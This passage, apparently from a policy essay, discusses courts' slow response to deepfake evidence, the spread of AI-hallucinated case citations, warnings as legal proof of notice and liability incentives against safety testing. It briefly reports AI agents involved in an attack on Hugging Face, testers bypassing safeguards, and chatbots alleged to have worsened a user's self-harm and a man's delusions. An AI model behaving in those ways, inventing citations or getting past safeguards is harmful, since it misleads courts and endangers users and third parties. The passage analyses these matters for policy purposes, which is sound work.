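Rule 707 would not address a fake that a party presents as genuine. Under the existing Rule 901, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic. Mitchell, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, recounts that the defence in *USA v. Khalilian* argued that a recording of threats might be a deepfake. When prosecutors suggested that somebody familiar with the defendant's voice could identify it, the judge replied, "That's probably enough to get it in." A good imitation of the defendant's voice would also pass that test.

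Under the committee's draft Rule 901(c), the party challenging the recording would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that generative AI had fabricated it. The party offering the recording would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely genuine than not.

Suppose a judge thinks a video is 30% likely to be genuine, though a reasonable jury could find it genuine. Today the jury would see the video, but under the draft rule the judge would exclude it if the challenger had completed the first step.

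The committee has kept this draft in reserve since 2025, mainly because courts have seen few deepfake disputes. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts, only 15 of the 931 judges who responded had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Some committee members added that courts have always handled forgeries and that presenting fake evidence is already a crime. The Justice Department worried that a new rule would encourage defendants to challenge genuine recordings and delay trials.

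The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts challenges to evidence rather than fakes. Nobody challenges a fake that has fooled everyone, so a low number could mean that deepfakes are rare or that they are too convincing to be challenged. One response described a defendant who pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice after fabricating audio or video evidence that led to another person's indictment before anyone exposed it as fake.

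Judges do catch some fake evidence. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that a supposed witness on video had a monotone voice, fuzzy features and repeated expressions, and she dismissed the case, Jeffrey reports in *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*. Fake videos made with later models may not have those flaws.

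UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the committee wanted a text it could adopt rapidly if problems arose. But Furman told members in May that even if they published the draft that summer, it could not take effect until December 1, 2028. Keeping a draft in reserve saves the time needed to write it, but comments and approvals would still take more than two years.

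Publishing the draft in May would probably have been better, since the committee could still have dropped it after reading the comments. One member objected that the public expects a published proposal to be ready for adoption. That procedural concern is reasonable, but it seems minor compared with another year's delay.

The specialists met the committee in Boston on October 15. Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, said she did not think there would be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people could no longer tell the latest models' output from authentic material, according to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA*. These were warnings about AI capability from companies that build the technology to a body with the power to respond. Furman said that, despite all the predictions, the courts had not yet seen many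 such cases.

Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panel on Rule 707 struggled to separate AI output from ordinary uses of software, and that the committee appeared divided over deepfakes. On November 3, Overley wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Of the four links in the chain, detection and delivery worked, but the committee wanted incidents before acting on a warning about capability.

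Ontario has moved faster. Its Civil Rules Committee consulted lawyers in 2025 and has since sent the attorney general a proposal that would require parties to disclose details of the AI systems behind their evidence. Some Toronto lawyers told the committee that existing rules were adequate, an objection the American committee also heard. In Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), a member of the subcommittee that drafted the proposals expected the final text soon.

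### Cases that never existed

Judges have responded much more readily to lawyers who cite imaginary cases. A language model can invent a case that sounds real, with a judge, a date and a quotation. Although warnings about invented cases are about AI's unreliability rather than its growing ability, they are useful for studying how people respond to warnings, because judges have issued hundreds of them and often attached penalties.

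The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers relied on ChatGPT and filed a brief citing cases that didn't exist. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and newspapers around the world reported it. The programmer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, Willison (2025) called this naive.

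The Divisional Court in England gave a stronger warning in June 2025, when it considered two cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court said that guidance to lawyers was not enough alone, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent further mistakes. It warned that lawyers who cited false cases risked contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

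Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The totals below come from that database, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and the company Vaquill AI.

| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous row |
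|---|---|---|
| About the end of May 2025 | 129 | – |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | about 3 |
| May 8, 2026 | 1,398 | 5.3 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.1 |

The *Mata* fine and the *Ayinde* warning didn't stop the problem, which grew quickly in the second half of 2025. But the rate of new entries has been steady at about five a day in 2026. If people used AI more for legal work during those months, the share of filings with invented cases may have fallen. The sanctions could have helped, but so could better models or software that checks citations. We can't tell from the database, because it doesn't count correct filings and its total depends on how many decisions Charlotin and his contributors can find.

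Warnings have had a limited effect partly because many of the people who file invented citations are representing themselves. Of the 50 most recent cases that Charlotin listed in early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. The lawyers had professional bodies to warn them and careers to protect, but someone fighting a mortgage company without a lawyer has probably never heard of *Mata* and may never file another case.

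In the list, courts imposed financial penalties of $1,000 to $17,200 on 9 of the 18 lawyers, but on none of the people representing themselves, who mostly received warnings. This is fair, since people representing themselves have no legal training, but it means the strongest deterrent applies to lawyers, the smaller group.

The remaining four cases include some of the most troubling. In one, the Supreme Court of Georgia cancelled a trial court's order and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In another, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist. A judge can check whether a case cited by a lawyer exists, but the judge's own mistake may stand unless somebody appeals.

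Lawyers who use specialised research software still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found invented or incorrect material in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools that look up real documents before answering. It also describes a new court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. The rule is sensible because it puts the warning in front of everyone who files, including people who don't read legal news. In October, however, staff papers for the federal committee on civil procedure advised against a new rule, arguing that the existing rule on lawyers' filings already gave judges enough power, Baker Botts reports.

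### A warning as proof of knowledge

An ignored warning can also matter in court years later, because it can help prove that a company knew about a danger. In a negligence case, the person suing generally has to show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so and thereby caused harm. Foreseeability means that a reasonable company could have expected this kind of harm. Notice means that the company knew of the danger or had enough information that it should have known.

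The American judge Learned Hand described reasonable care with a simple formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. The calculation has the same form as the earlier one about company thresholds, except that L includes losses to everyone the company owes a duty, not only the company's own losses.

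Suppose a $5 million filter would prevent an attack that has a 2% chance of happening. The attack would cost the developer $100 million and hospitals $1 billion. The developer would leave the filter out if it counted only its own expected loss of $2 million. A court that counted the hospitals' expected loss of $20 million would call that negligent. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but the example shows how liability could bring a company's interests closer to the public's.

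A system card can help the hospitals' lawyers establish P, the probability of harm. If the developer reported in it that testers got past the safeguards in one attempt in twelve, the developer can hardly claim that nobody could have expected an attack to succeed. But the card may also help the developer by showing careful testing, extra filters and restricted access. Publishing a risk doesn't prove negligence, though a document is more damaging if it describes a risk that the developer then did nothing about.

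The warning must also be about the danger that caused the harm. An essay about the risk that AI will destroy civilisation is poor evidence that a developer knew about a weakness in one product. OpenAI's internal alert of June 27, 2026 would be far stronger evidence in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, because it was about the agents and reached staff who could have stopped the test.

A court could also learn more about that alert than METR and Redwood Research did, since their review didn't cover June. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually obtain the other's relevant internal messages through discovery. Hugging Face's lawyers could ask what the staff on call saw in June and why they let the test continue. Few other recipients of a warning can get such direct evidence of what happened at the decision link.

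Plaintiffs in several chatbot cases already argue that the developer knew of the risk beforehand. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) describes another California suit, which claims that GPT-4o intensified a man's delusions before a murder-suicide and that OpenAI released the model despite known safety risks.

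A judge or jury may reject these allegations, which concern harm to people who talked to a chatbot or lived with someone who did. A suit by the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack would be harder to win, because the developer could argue that it owed the victim no duty or that the attacker alone was responsible. A precise earlier warning about such attacks would weaken the second argument, since courts are less willing to excuse a defendant when the crime was exactly the danger it should have guarded against.

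### The incentive to keep quiet

If warnings can help people sue, companies may stop writing them down. When a developer publishes frank test results, its opponents can use them as evidence, so its lawyers might reasonably prefer a system card with very little information. Running no tests would also leave the developer with less to hand over.

In a simplified example, a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in harm. Victims would win their lawsuit 30% of the time without a test report and 60% with one. The developer's expected damages are $1.5 million if it doesn't test (0.01 × 0.3 × $500 million) and $3 million if it tests but changes nothing. If the test leads to a repair that halves the chance of harm, expected damages return to $1.5 million. Testing saves the developer money only if the repair lowers expected damages below $1.5 million by more than the combined cost of the test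 and repair.

Liability therefore discourages tests mainly when the developer doesn't expect to act on the results. The public may need those tests most. A developer that could respond to a bad result only by halting a valuable model has a strong reason not to test it, and nobody else may be able to test the model before its release.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* predicted instead that fear of liability would lead companies to report too much. Both could happen at once if a company sent every minor finding to a government office in confidence, to show that it hid nothing, but published as little as possible.

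The law already limits how much a developer gains by staying ignorant of a risk. A developer can be negligent if it should have known about a danger, so skipping a standard test may count as carelessness. Leaving a result out of the system card doesn't reliably hide it, because plaintiffs can request internal documents during discovery. But American courts usually reserve punitive damages, which can far exceed the victim's loss, for worse conduct than carelessness, such as consciously ignoring a known risk. It is harder to show that a developer did this if it never tested for the risk.

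Protected reporting would reduce the penalty for honesty. In American aviation, pilots can report unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties if they report promptly. Similarly, under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that companies don't leave dangerous things unrepaired for fear of seeming to admit fault.

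A law on AI could likewise stop people from using a developer's report to the government as proof of negligence. California's SB 53 doesn't do this. It exempts reports from public records requests, but that doesn't by itself prevent a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy. The protection should cover only the report and leave victims free to obtain the underlying test results and internal messages. Otherwise, a company could make the most damaging evidence against it unusable in court by sending it to a regulator.

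Mandatory testing addresses the incentive more directly, because a developer can't avoid learning about a danger by declining to look. If every developer has to run comparable tests, a bad result no longer singles out the most candid company. The EU's testing duty largely lets developers choose the tests and word the results. An outside tester with the right to publish would be less inclined to soften the findings, though a developer's lawyers would still have good reason to dispute them.
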